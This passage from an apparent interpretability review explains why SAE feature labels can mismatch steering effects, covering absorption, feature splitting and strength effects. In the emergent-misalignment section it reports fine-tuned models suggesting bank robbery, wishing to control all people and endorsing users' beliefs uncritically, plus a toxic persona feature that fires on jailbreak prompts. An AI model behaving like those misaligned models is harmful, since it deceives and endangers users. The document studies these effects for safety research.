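If a second meaning explains a surprising steering result, that meaning should usually appear among the feature's weaker activations. Chanin and colleagues found that a small dictionary mixes concepts about equally into the encoder and the decoder. If steering with a feature produces text about prisoners because of this mixing, the feature should also fire on texts about prisoners, though perhaps too weakly for those texts to reach the top 20.

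In the worked example, suppose a corpus has equal numbers of medical and prisoner texts, with strengths spread evenly from 0 to 10. Someone reading the texts in order of decreasing activation would find only medical texts until the activation fell to 6, three-quarters of the maximum activation. Below that, about 57% of the texts are about prisoners. Real features won't have such a sharp boundary, but the second group should still have a recognisable theme, unlike the miscellaneous texts that often activate a feature very weakly.

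That theme also has to match the steered output. If steering produces text about prisoners and the weaker activations are on text about railway timetables, the feature may well be polysemantic, but its second meaning doesn't explain the result. Chanin and colleagues didn't examine weaker activations in this way, so the prediction is based on the mechanism and the worked example rather than on a direct test.

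Even if the feature fires on no texts about prisoners, it could still carry both meanings. In an SAE with an activation threshold of 7, the feature would stay off on every prisoner text and fire only on the strongest medical ones, but its decoder would still write both meanings. One can check by looking at the encoder's values before the threshold is applied. For the mixed feature, these values rise as a text becomes more about prisoners, while for the clinical-notes feature they don't change with how much a text is about people in care.

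## When the concept is wider than the examples

Patients and prisoners could also be two cases of one concept, such as people who depend on others for their care, even if the top-activating examples show only the medical cases. A coherent concept can look narrower than it is for at least three reasons. The examples may show what the feature detects but not what it adds. More specific features may fire in its place on some cases. Or the examples may share a tone or a kind of speaker that a summary of their topics leaves out.

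### Business competition and war

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. No one would guess either pattern from the other, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. The researchers conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings.

An encoder and a decoder might divide a concept like this because the text already contains part of it. When two firms are competing to buy a third, "war" is a likely word after "bidding". The business context is already there, so the encoder only has to recognise the situation and the decoder only has to make "war" more likely. The "hair" feature described earlier may work similarly.

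If that is right, steering on unrelated text would supply only half of the concept. After a neutral opening such as "I think", the model might write about tanks, which would look like a clear mismatch with a label about business. In a report on supermarkets, the same steering might produce "price war". This is a prediction, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report this comparison for the feature.

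To see how common such cases are, they took 100 random features from Gemma Scope, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. For each feature, they compared a description written from the top-activating examples with one written from the logit-lens tokens, then sorted the pairs by hand.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share |
|---|---|
| Similar: both describe the same thing | 41% |
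| Composition: they describe different aspects that combine into a fuller concept | 23% |
| Abstraction: the tokens suggest a broader concept than the examples | 23% |
| Different: no clear relation | 13% |

So for almost half of the features, a single wider or combined concept could cover what the examples missed. With a sample of 100, each 23% figure could be off by about 8 points either way. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also considered only descriptions that passed both their firing and steering tests. This leaves out the worst descriptions, so the share of unrelated pairs among all features may be higher.

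The line between "composition" and "different" is hard to draw. In one pair classed as a composition, the examples are about political events and milestones, and the tokens are about days, weeks and months. The combined concept might be something like the date of an election. In another pair, classed as different, the examples mention notable places, organisations and events, while the tokens suggest self-reflection and purpose. These could also be combined, with more of a stretch, into a concept such as pilgrimages.

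A useful control would be to pair the input description of one feature with the output description of another, mix these pairs with the real ones, and have people sort them all without knowing which are which. If they found a composition in 20% of the random pairs, the 23% would mean very little. They would probably find abstraction in fewer random pairs, because the broader description has to include the narrower one.

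### How specific features take over a general feature's cases

A feature can also stop firing in some contexts because other features fire there instead, while its decoder stays the same. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this "feature absorption". It arises when one concept implies another. For example, "short" starts with S, so a model that represents "short" should represent "starts with S" at the same time.

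Suppose the general concept is dependence on care and the specific one is imprisonment, and that every text about prisoners is also about people in care. Let the first dimension now measure care and the second imprisonment. A ward note is at (1, 0) and a prison report is at (1, 1). With all biases at zero, an SAE could represent these texts in either of two ways:

| Feature | Encoder | Decoder | Activation on ward note | Activation on prison report |
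|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, without absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Prison, without absorption | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Care, with absorption | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Prison, with absorption | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The autoencoder rebuilds both texts exactly with or without absorption. But on the prison report, the total activation is 2 without absorption and 1 with it, so a penalty on activity favours absorption. If the penalty also accounts for the length of the decoder direction, as in the formula given earlier, it is still lower with absorption, at √2 (about 1.4) rather than 2.

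With absorption, the care feature doesn't fire on the prison report, although its decoder direction still represents only care. If other specific features take over the examples about foster children and nursing-home residents in the same way, the care feature may fire only on ward notes. It then gets the label "clinical notes", but steering with it adds dependence on care in general, with nothing specifically medical.

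Chanin and colleagues prove the general version of this calculation. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), let p₁₁ be the share of texts that contain both concepts, and let p₁₀ be the share that contain only the general one. The reconstruction is perfect at every δ, and the average activity of the two features is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls as δ rises. The proof assumes that the concepts are at right angles and that the weights change only in the way δ describes. But Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data with four concepts, where nothing forced the weights into this form. When the concepts appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept appeared only alongside another, training produced the pattern in the table.

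A real example occurs in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on most words that start with S but not on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fires there instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that best identifies words starting with S. That is about a fifth of the general feature's cosine, but the "short" feature is about five times as active on the word, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction.

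Two ablations show that the model uses this contribution. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's decoder direction before ablating the feature, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and more of it in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. Its measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature clearly replaces it. But all the measurements on real models use the first letters of words. First letters are convenient because the right answer is always known, but they may not be typical of concepts such as care.

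So there is good evidence that general features miss some of their cases and that specific features write the general direction in those cases. That this can produce a surprising steering result is an inference. The "starts with S" feature still fires on most words that start with S, and its top examples would support the correct label. Absorption could explain the clinical-notes feature only if it removed nearly every kind of case except one.

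It isn't obvious why the medical cases would be the ones to remain. The formula above implies that absorbing a specific concept saves more when that concept is more common, and there is a great deal of medical text. One possible reason is that medical vocabulary often appears without anyone being in care, for example in drug leaflets, while prisoners are always in someone's custody. Absorption was much weaker in another artificial experiment, where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature's activation on inputs with both concepts fell from 1.00 to 0.67, instead of to zero. Features for medical vocabulary might therefore leave the care feature active on ward notes, while features for prisoners turn it off on prison reports.

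The clinical-notes feature could also be the specific feature that absorbed the general one. It would then fire only on clinical notes, but steering with it would add both clinical notes and care, much like the invented feature in the first section. This explanation needs fewer assumptions, because only one general direction has to end up in one specific feature. But the general direction may be only a small part of the feature's decoder. In the "short" feature it is 0.12 of the decoder's length, so steering with that feature would mostly add other things about the word "short".

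### What changes with the size of the dictionary

Whether a feature looks narrow also depends on how many features the SAE has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved.

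Some features reduced the error, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it, because they repeated what the smaller SAE already represented. For GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that a cosine similarity of about 0.7 separated the two groups fairly well. A feature was usually a repeat if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above this threshold with some decoder direction in the smaller SAE.

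Many of the repeats come from feature splitting, where one general feature in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and ordinary text encoded in base64.

The cosines suggest how splitting could lead to unexpected steering. If a specific feature has a cosine of 0.7 with the old general one, steering with it at strength 10 adds 7 units in the general direction. The specific feature's examples may all be ward notes, but much of what steering adds is the direction the old feature used for ward notes, prison reports and nursing homes alike. This is an inference from geometry, since moving features between SAEs doesn't show how the model behaves under steering. The old direction may also have mostly represented something else the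 texts share, such as the format of an official record.

Larger dictionaries can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, so only one needs to be active. Leask and colleagues found signs of this in real SAEs by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If steering with that feature made a model write about other physicists, the output would be broader than the examples but still come from part of the concept.

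A larger SAE doesn't necessarily have labels that match steering effects more closely. Its features fire in narrower contexts, but their decoders can still contain the broader concepts.

### Persona features and bad medical advice

Absorption and splitting involve concepts that contain other concepts. The most detailed evidence for features wider than their examples involves a different kind of concept, the character a model plays.

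Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of insecure code examples, and found that this made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that bad advice has the same effect. They created 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned on 44 separate questions, while the correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

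To explain this, the OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity on the 44 questions had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each feature, using the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers. The table describes the four with the strongest effects.

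| Feature | Top-activating web text | Some logit-lens tokens | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotes from morally questionable characters | killing, attackers, executions | Villainous answers and more illegal recommendations |
| Sarcastic advice | Long satirical passages of bad advice | align, mission, util | More misaligned answers |
| Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks | fake, pretend, Galileo | More misaligned answers, including factual errors |
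| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic comments by characters | magically, idiot, rob | More misaligned answers, many of them absurd |

For the sarcastic-advice feature, the logit-lens tokens have no evident theme, so they would not have helped anyone to predict the steering effect.

The toxic persona feature shows how a list of topics can miss the concept. Its top examples on the web include German airmen joking about the houses they shot at in the Second World War, a mock-boastful history of Texas, and a report on an award for sexist remarks. Each passage features someone with an ugly attitude, which a summary by topic, such as "war, politics and social commentary", would leave out. When Wang and colleagues steered the model with the feature and prompted it to make one wish, it generated a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people.

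In chat data, the feature fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones. The feature responded most to prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these from ordinary prompts with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93 (chance is 0.5). This supports "persona" over a broader reading such as "harmful requests", because the other jailbreaks also ask for harmful things.

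They also tested why training on bad advice would strengthen this feature. Steering the original GPT-4o with the feature made the answers in all the incorrect-advice datasets more likely and those in almost all the correct-advice datasets less likely. A model can therefore get better at predicting bad medical advice by becoming more like the toxic persona, and it then picks up the persona's other behaviour too.

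These results are strong evidence that the feature influences misaligned behaviour, but weaker evidence that we could have predicted this from its examples. Wang and colleagues used the steered answers as part of the evidence when they named the feature, so the match between the name and the steering effect is not a successful prediction. They also chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, and not all ten have an obvious connection to it. One fires on first-person reflective prose and promotes words such as "relish" and "joy". Another fires on fiction and narration of many genres. A persona might cover both, but the examples can be explained without one.

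### A feature for political argument

In a follow-up on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, chose features in a different way. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each feature's decoder direction had contributed to the difference. For a decoder direction d, the contribution to an answer at one token is approximately

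−(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the model's activity at that token, ā is its average activity over many prompts, and g measures how quickly the answer becomes less likely as the activity changes. The value is high when the activity already points along d more than usual and pointing further along d would make the answer more likely.

The feature with the largest difference fires most on long political arguments about policy, government and ideological conflict. Its logit-lens tokens include "outrage", "screaming", "revolt" and "evil". Steering a separate, aligned model with it produced aggressive, incendiary text and increased misalignment by 53%, more than any other feature tested. The same feature ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. Steering with the feature increased that behaviour by 40%.

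Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. That name fits the examples, the tokens and the steered text, whereas "political argumentation" fits only the examples. An automated description of the examples mentioned "emotionally charged public commentary", which pointed to the wider concept, but shortening that description to a label would probably have dropped the emotion and kept the politics. It is less clear why provocation should make a model endorse a user's beliefs, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the connection surprising.

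Their formula does not use the encoder. On the invented prison report at (1, 4), the clinical-notes feature is off, but the report's activity along the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) is 3.8. The method could therefore attribute an answer about prisoners to the feature even though the feature never fired. This makes the method well suited to finding directions to steer with, but less suited to showing that a feature's own firing caused the behaviour. In their comparison, clear steering effects were more common among the 100 features the method selected than among the 100 whose activation differed most between the two models.

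### Open models, and the effect of good advice

In May 2025, researchers partly replicated the work on GPT-4o with two smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They again found features whose examples and steering effects suggest a character. One in Llama fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil persona, and steering with it made the model write that it wanted to cause a nuclear disaster. One in Qwen fires on fictional villains such as Sauron. Ablating ten selected features in one layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers in each model but didn't eliminate them.

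Fine-tuning on *good* medical advice also strengthened many of the same features, though usually by less. One suggestion, offered with very low confidence, is that chat training suppresses these features and any further fine-tuning weakens the suppression. If so, a villain feature can become more active after training on bad medical advice without representing anything in the advice.

This objection doesn't apply to steering and ablation, which test what a feature does regardless of what made it stronger. The result also doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation, since bad advice had the larger effect and, in GPT-4o, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones. But the size of the increase needs to be compared with the change after harmless training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends the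 same kind of matched control for studying how personas change during fine-tuning.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found that features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation were stronger afterward. Steering aligned models with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that models learn such characters from ordinary human writing before fine-tuning.

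### When a wide concept explains too much

One can explain away almost any mismatch between what a feature fires on and what it steers toward by choosing the concept after seeing the output, but an account that could fit any output doesn't explain the one that occurred. For example, if steering with a "clinical notes" feature produces text about prisoners, one can say the concept is dependence on care, and if it produces railway timetables, one can say the concept is records that staff keep on a schedule.

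The claim becomes testable when someone states the concept, including what it excludes, before looking at new outputs. The original outputs, about patients and prisoners, fit both "dependence on care" and "life in institutions." New outputs could distinguish the two, because the first concept predicts that steering will also bring up infants at home but not army barracks, and the second predicts the reverse.

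Some of the persona results already rule out very wide readings. If the toxic persona feature stood for bad answers in general, steering with it should have increased both factual errors and illegal recommendations, but Wang and colleagues found an increase only in illegal recommendations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the problem of timing by identifying a set of persona directions before the model is made misaligned. It compares them with random directions and tests whether they represent a persona rather than only a style of writing. Because the concept is identified first, its predictions can be tested against the later behaviour, which isn't possible with a name chosen to fit that behaviour.

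If "clinical notes" is a care feature that lost its other cases to absorption, other features must fire on text about prisoners and foster children and write the care direction there. If a search of the dictionary finds no such features, absorption isn't the explanation, even if "dependence on care" describes the steered text well.

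## How context and steering strength change the effect

A feature may have different steering effects in different prompts, because the layers above the SAE respond to the added vector together with whatever the prompt has already put into the residual stream. We can compare a feature's label with its steering effect only if it has a single effect.

The clinical-notes feature from the first section has a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), where the first axis is clinical vocabulary and the second is care. Suppose the model writes about prisoners only when a unit in a later layer, with value ReLU(care − 10), is active. Steering at strength 10 adds 6 to the vocabulary axis and 8 to the care axis. In a recipe, the care axis goes from 0 to 8, so the unit stays off and the model writes some medical jargon. In a story about a family visiting a grandmother in hospital, the care axis might start at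 6. Steering then raises it to 14, which turns the unit on, and the model writes about prisoners. At strength 20, prisoners appear in the recipe too, because its care axis reaches 16.

Steering with this feature adds a vector in the same direction every time, but people could still disagree about whether its label fits. Someone who tried only the recipe at strength 10 would say it does, while someone who tried the story, or the higher strength, would report a mismatch.

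Real models contain many such units. They also rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before each block uses it, so adding a large steering vector shrinks the part that came from the prompt.

### Removing one feature in many prompts

Hoang and colleagues measured how much a feature's effect varies with the prompt, using ablation rather than steering. They used three SAEs, each with about 65,000 features and trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

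They ran the model twice on each prompt where a feature was active. In one run, they replaced the residual-stream vector at the last token with the SAE's reconstruction. In the other, they used the same reconstruction with the feature set to zero. The difference between the two sets of logits is the feature's effect in that prompt. Because both runs use the reconstruction, the difference doesn't include the change caused by the SAE's reconstruction error.

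They then divided each difference by its length, which leaves only its direction v. For n prompts, the mean agreement between these directions is

C = Σ vᵢ · vₖ / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and k, and vᵢ · vₖ is the cosine between the two effects. C is 1 if removing the feature always changes the logits in the same direction. Hoang and colleagues say that a feature has a single stable direction if C is at least 0.80. If each effect consists of a shared part and an unrelated remainder, a value of 0.80 puts every effect within about 27 degrees of the shared direction.

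A low C can mean several things. For example, a feature might push the logits one way in two prompts and exactly the opposite way in two others. All four effects lie on one axis, but two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so C is −0.33. Hoang and colleagues therefore also test whether the effects lie on one axis, form a few clusters or stay within a small number of dimensions.

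C can also be low for a feature that does the same job each time. For example, a feature might help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and removing it might lower only that word's logit. Across four prompts with four different words, the four effects would be at right angles to each other, so C would be 0.

### Value-like and pointer-like features

Hoang and colleagues call features that copy "pointer-like", after the programming term for a reference to where data is stored. A pointer-like feature supports an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt supplies. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the concept of Paris, that doesn't change with the prompt.

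Hoang and colleagues looked for pointer-like features using four tasks, each with 50,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. In the first, the model continues a repeated sequence of random words. In the second, the prompt attaches labels to trigger words, and the model has to give the right label. The third uses rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". The fourth is translation, which they treat as a hybrid because the prompt sets the task but the answer depends on vocabulary the model already knows. They kept features that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts.

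These features do matter for the tasks. In one SAE, setting the nine features for the trigger-word task to zero reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Setting nine other features with similar activity to zero instead left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

To find value-like features, they used prompts about which country a city is in and searched for features that make the model answer "Japan" when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris. They analysed the features active in enough prompts to give at least eight measurable effects.

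| Features | Number analysed | One stable direction | A few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

The 239 pointer-like features include those for translation and count a feature again for each task in which it appears.

Few pointer-like features have one stable direction, as expected, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features, or about 0.2%, had a single direction. That share is no higher than for pointer-like features, even though a feature for France might be expected to do much the same thing everywhere. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing such a feature might make rival countries more likely in one prompt and other languages more likely in another.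 The effects of value-like features did stay within a few dimensions more often, in between 14% and 36% of cases, compared with about 1% for pointer-like features.

In the ReLU SAE, the effects of 159 of the 239 pointer-like features and 4,760 of the 7,715 value-like features matched none of the patterns, including the one for widely scattered effects. Their geometry is undefined, which doesn't mean it is random, so this table doesn't show that almost no feature has a consistent meaning for the model.

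The method also gives weak effects the same weight as strong ones, because it divides each effect by its length. The search for country features selected 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, a fifth of the dictionary, and many probably contribute very little to naming a country. In at least one check of their calculations, Hoang and colleagues ran the model in a low-precision number format. If they did so throughout, rounding error could account for much of the direction of the weakest effects.

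Agreement between logits is also a stricter standard than agreement in meaning. A feature for coffee should make "coffee" more likely after "a cup of" and perhaps "poured" more likely after "the barista". Those are different directions in logit space, but a reader would say both outputs are about coffee. Ronge and colleagues saw this consistency in meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. When they turned up a feature labeled as expressions of regret, mourning and sadness, the model wrote sad text after an opening about summer, and even after "The best thing that ever happened to me was", though the individual words presumably differed a lot.

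These results come from ablations, so we don't know whether steering effects would agree more or less across prompts. They could agree more, since strong enough steering may override the prompt's influence. Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of one model, with at most 64 prompts per feature, and they don't claim that the pattern holds elsewhere. Their results are good evidence that the exact change in the output depends on the prompt, but much weaker evidence that the topic of that change does.

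### A disclaimer feature that turned contemplative

Researchers usually check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compare this to reading one cell of a larger table, which they call the steering grid. Its columns are steering strengths, and its rows are what the experimenter adds: the feature alone, several features together, or a random direction.

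They filled in much of this grid for Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba. They scaled the feature's decoder direction to length 1, multiplied it by the steering strength, and added the result to the residual stream at every token of the prompt and the reply. The residual-stream vector had an average length of about 1,577 over the prompt, so a strength of 500 is roughly a third of that length. In the replies the average length was about 840, so the same strength is a larger fraction of it.

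One feature had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because the model denies having thoughts or emotions in many of its top examples. The researchers steered with this feature while the model answered eight questions about its nature, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 12 replies to each question at each steering strength. They counted a reply as intact if it never repeated a run of five words and its number of distinct words was at least 60% of its total word count.

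| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Intact replies | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Disclaimers became much rarer at a strength of 500, although one would expect from the label that they would stay common or become more common as the strength increased. The model instead wrote lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.6 to 15.2 per 100 words. A similar pattern appeared on eight other prompts.

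Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes only what the feature does near its usual values, and that the contemplative voice is a second form of the same direction. However, they gave the feature's four strongest examples to two language-model labellers who didn't know the original label, and both described introspective reflection on personal thoughts and growth, without mentioning disclaimers. A contemplative voice fits that description, so the mismatch may be due as much to a poor original label as to the steering strength.

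Another labeller, which read steered replies to a wider set of prompts, noted that the contemplative framing appeared on any topic, including recipes and car engines. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret this as a property of the feature that its top examples can't show. But they had added the feature to every token of those replies, so the framing may have appeared in the recipes only because they added the feature there.

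Only 12 of the 96 replies at strength 500 were intact. The others mostly repeated the same few phrases about pondering the nature of thought. The text had clearly moved to a new subject, but its breakdown could partly explain the drop in disclaimers.

The same experiment on Gemma-2-2B-it gave much cleaner text. The effect appeared when the researchers turned down a feature labeled as AI self-disclaimers and comparisons with humans. At −200, about a quarter of the stream's average length, all 36 replies were written mainly as "we", compared with 6% of the unsteered ones. Disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%. The replies were almost as varied as unsteered text, and 89% were intact.

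This is good evidence that a label can miss a coherent effect, but weaker evidence that the feature switches from one behaviour to another. Every reply used "we" and 61% still had a disclaimer, so at least 22 of the 36 replies did both. The change was also gradual. At −100, 86% of the replies already used "we", and none did at any strength above zero. A feature that makes the model speak as an individual AI would give this result, because turning it down would weaken both the "I" and the disclaimers.

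Negative steering can push the model into a state that the feature itself can never produce. A feature's activation can't fall below zero, so this happens when the experimenter subtracts more than the feature was contributing. The model's response may then be fluent but still be weak evidence of what the feature does on ordinary text.

### Broken text that passes the usual checks

A change in the text might just be damage, so we need a way to measure damage. The standard detector that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags a reply if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. It flagged none of the contemplative replies at strength 500, although their words were less than half as varied as in unsteered replies. A model can repeat whole phrases at length without triggering any of the three rules.

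Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is under the unsteered model. It favoured the wrong text here because repeated phrases are easy to predict. One feature produced little more than words and commas in a loop, and this output was only 1.3 times as surprising as normal text. The contemplative replies were 6.8 times as surprising.

Two features from the same set as the disclaimer feature responded differently to increasing steering strength. Raising the strength of one, labeled "humans creating art", from −1,000 to 500 steadily increased the share of replies with philosophical words from 0% to 99%. For the other, labeled "metaphysical questions", the share rose to 51% and then fell to 1% at strength 1,000. At that strength, 89% of the replies were word loops or strings of unrelated tokens, so the drop mostly reflects incoherent output rather than a switch to some other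 behaviour.

To look for more switches, the researchers generated 12,000 replies to test the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective replies with a typical philosophical vocabulary from other text. They decided in advance to count a feature as switching if, at some strength, the words typical of its examples became much rarer while the text still passed both of the checks just described. One feature met this rule, and its output was the loop of words and commas.

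They then ranked the steered outputs by how far their nouns had shifted from the unsteered ones and had language models examine the ten largest shifts. They told the models to reject each case unless the evidence was convincing, but in all 20 verdicts the models judged that the text had broken down.

The search found no further coherent switch, but that doesn't show such switches are rare. The original rule would have missed the contemplative voice too, because the words typical of the feature's examples became *more* common there and the text was too surprising. In Qwen, steering strongly enough to change the style also seems to damage the text. Gemma and Llama stayed coherent at the strengths where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw their effects, but nobody has run the 50-feature search on them. None of these tests had people rate the texts.

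### Random directions of the same size

Steering a model strongly enough in any direction will disturb it, so an odd output is evidence about a particular feature only if steering equally strongly in another direction doesn't produce it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen made this comparison for a kind of damage they saw in Qwen's recipes. When they turned down three features at once (for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos), Qwen sometimes kept a recipe's usual layout but replaced the content with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+". Turning down any one of the three by the same amount left the recipes intact. But changing three features distorts the stream more than changing one, so they also tested a single feature and 50 random directions at strengths that distorted it about as much as the three together.

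| What they added | Replies with invented codes | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| Philosophy-of-mind feature, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |

The three features together produced codes far more often than the random directions did, and several of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". But the random directions still reduced the variety of words by a third, exactly as much as the single feature did. On these two measures, steering Qwen with one real feature was not clearly different from steering it with a random direction.

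On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, turning down a feature for encyclopedic text about AI capabilities cut the variety of words on ordinary tasks to 0.27 of its normal value, while random directions of the same size left it at 0.90. This model's SAE is the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself. The other two were trained on base models and may fit the chat models less well.

A random direction is therefore a useful control, but perhaps too weak a one. Most random directions probably have little in common with the directions that later layers respond to, so a real feature may do more damage whatever it stands for. Other features from the same dictionary make a stricter control. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five more sets of three features, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks such as recipes, and matched the total size of the push. None of the 360 replies contained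 invented codes, but these sets caused more repetition than the original three features did. The standard detector flagged between 8% and 54% of the replies. The kind of damage depends on which features one adds, and a feature can do a lot of damage even when the broken text gives no clue to what the feature means.

### What strong steering does to a model's answers

All of these texts came from models with at most 8 billion parameters, at strengths the researchers chose to explore. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at its default strength on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A user describes a behaviour, such as being humorous, and the tool writes examples with and without it, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature.

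They tried 14 behaviours on 171 questions from MMLU, the academic knowledge test that Anthropic used for its range of safe strengths. For comparison, they also asked the model for each behaviour in the prompt. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Method | Accuracy, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Coherence, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither steering nor a request | 64% | 4.6 | 86% | 4.9 |
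| Request in the prompt | 66% | 4.6 | 87% | 4.9 |
| Auto Steer | 46% | 2.2 | 73% | 3.9 |

Asking the model for a behaviour did no measurable harm, so the losses come from the steering and not from the behaviour itself. Steering produced somewhat more of the behaviour than asking did, scoring 3.3 against 3.0 on the smaller model. The same default setting evidently does much more damage with some sets of features than with others. On the smaller model, accuracy was 61% when the tool made the answers concise but only 25% when it made them "educational".

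Some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors rather than lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it didn't mark its answer in the required way. They also tested only one tool, which steers with several features at once, at one strength. A lower strength might have kept most of the behaviour and avoided much of the damage. But the result shows that a default strength can be well inside the range where a model breaks down.

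Ronge and colleagues argue that within Anthropic's range of safe strengths, a model's test scores may stay high simply because steering the feature has hardly any effect on the model. Good scores therefore don't establish that a strength is suitable for checking a label.

In their replication on Llama-3.1-8B, Ronge and colleagues found that steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers changed little. In other models, however, Arad and colleagues had found the most direct effects on particular words in late layers. Ronge and colleagues needed a coefficient of only 2 to make the model say its favourite drink was coffee, but they used 10 for the sadness feature and 15 for a feature that makes the model write "would have".

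A feature for lists suggests how steering strength and context could change the effect. With a coefficient of 15, a prompt about photosynthesis produced a labeled list. With a coefficient of 5, the prompt "Let us talk about" produced text about making a list. Both outputs fit the feature's label, but someone who had seen only one might have described the feature differently. Since the prompt and the strength both changed, we can't tell which caused the difference. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem and don't measure how common it is.

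### Which mismatches could come from the intervention

If steering with a feature makes the model write about prisoners in a hospital story but not in a recipe, both results may be correct, and the model may use the feature in the same context-dependent way on ordinary text. Damage from strong steering, however, is mainly evidence about a state the model would never reach by itself, so a mismatch caused by damage need not mean the label is wrong.

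Of the earlier cases, the radiology features are the most likely to reflect damage, because Bouzid and colleagues did not compare them with random directions. The surgical wires and sarcoidosis that appeared with the scoliosis feature could be what that model writes under any strong enough steering. The "primary" feature that made a model repeat "school" at a high strength is a milder example.

The intervention could also have produced the triage result in the opposite way, by steering too weakly. A test that barely disturbs the model can't show that a label is wrong.

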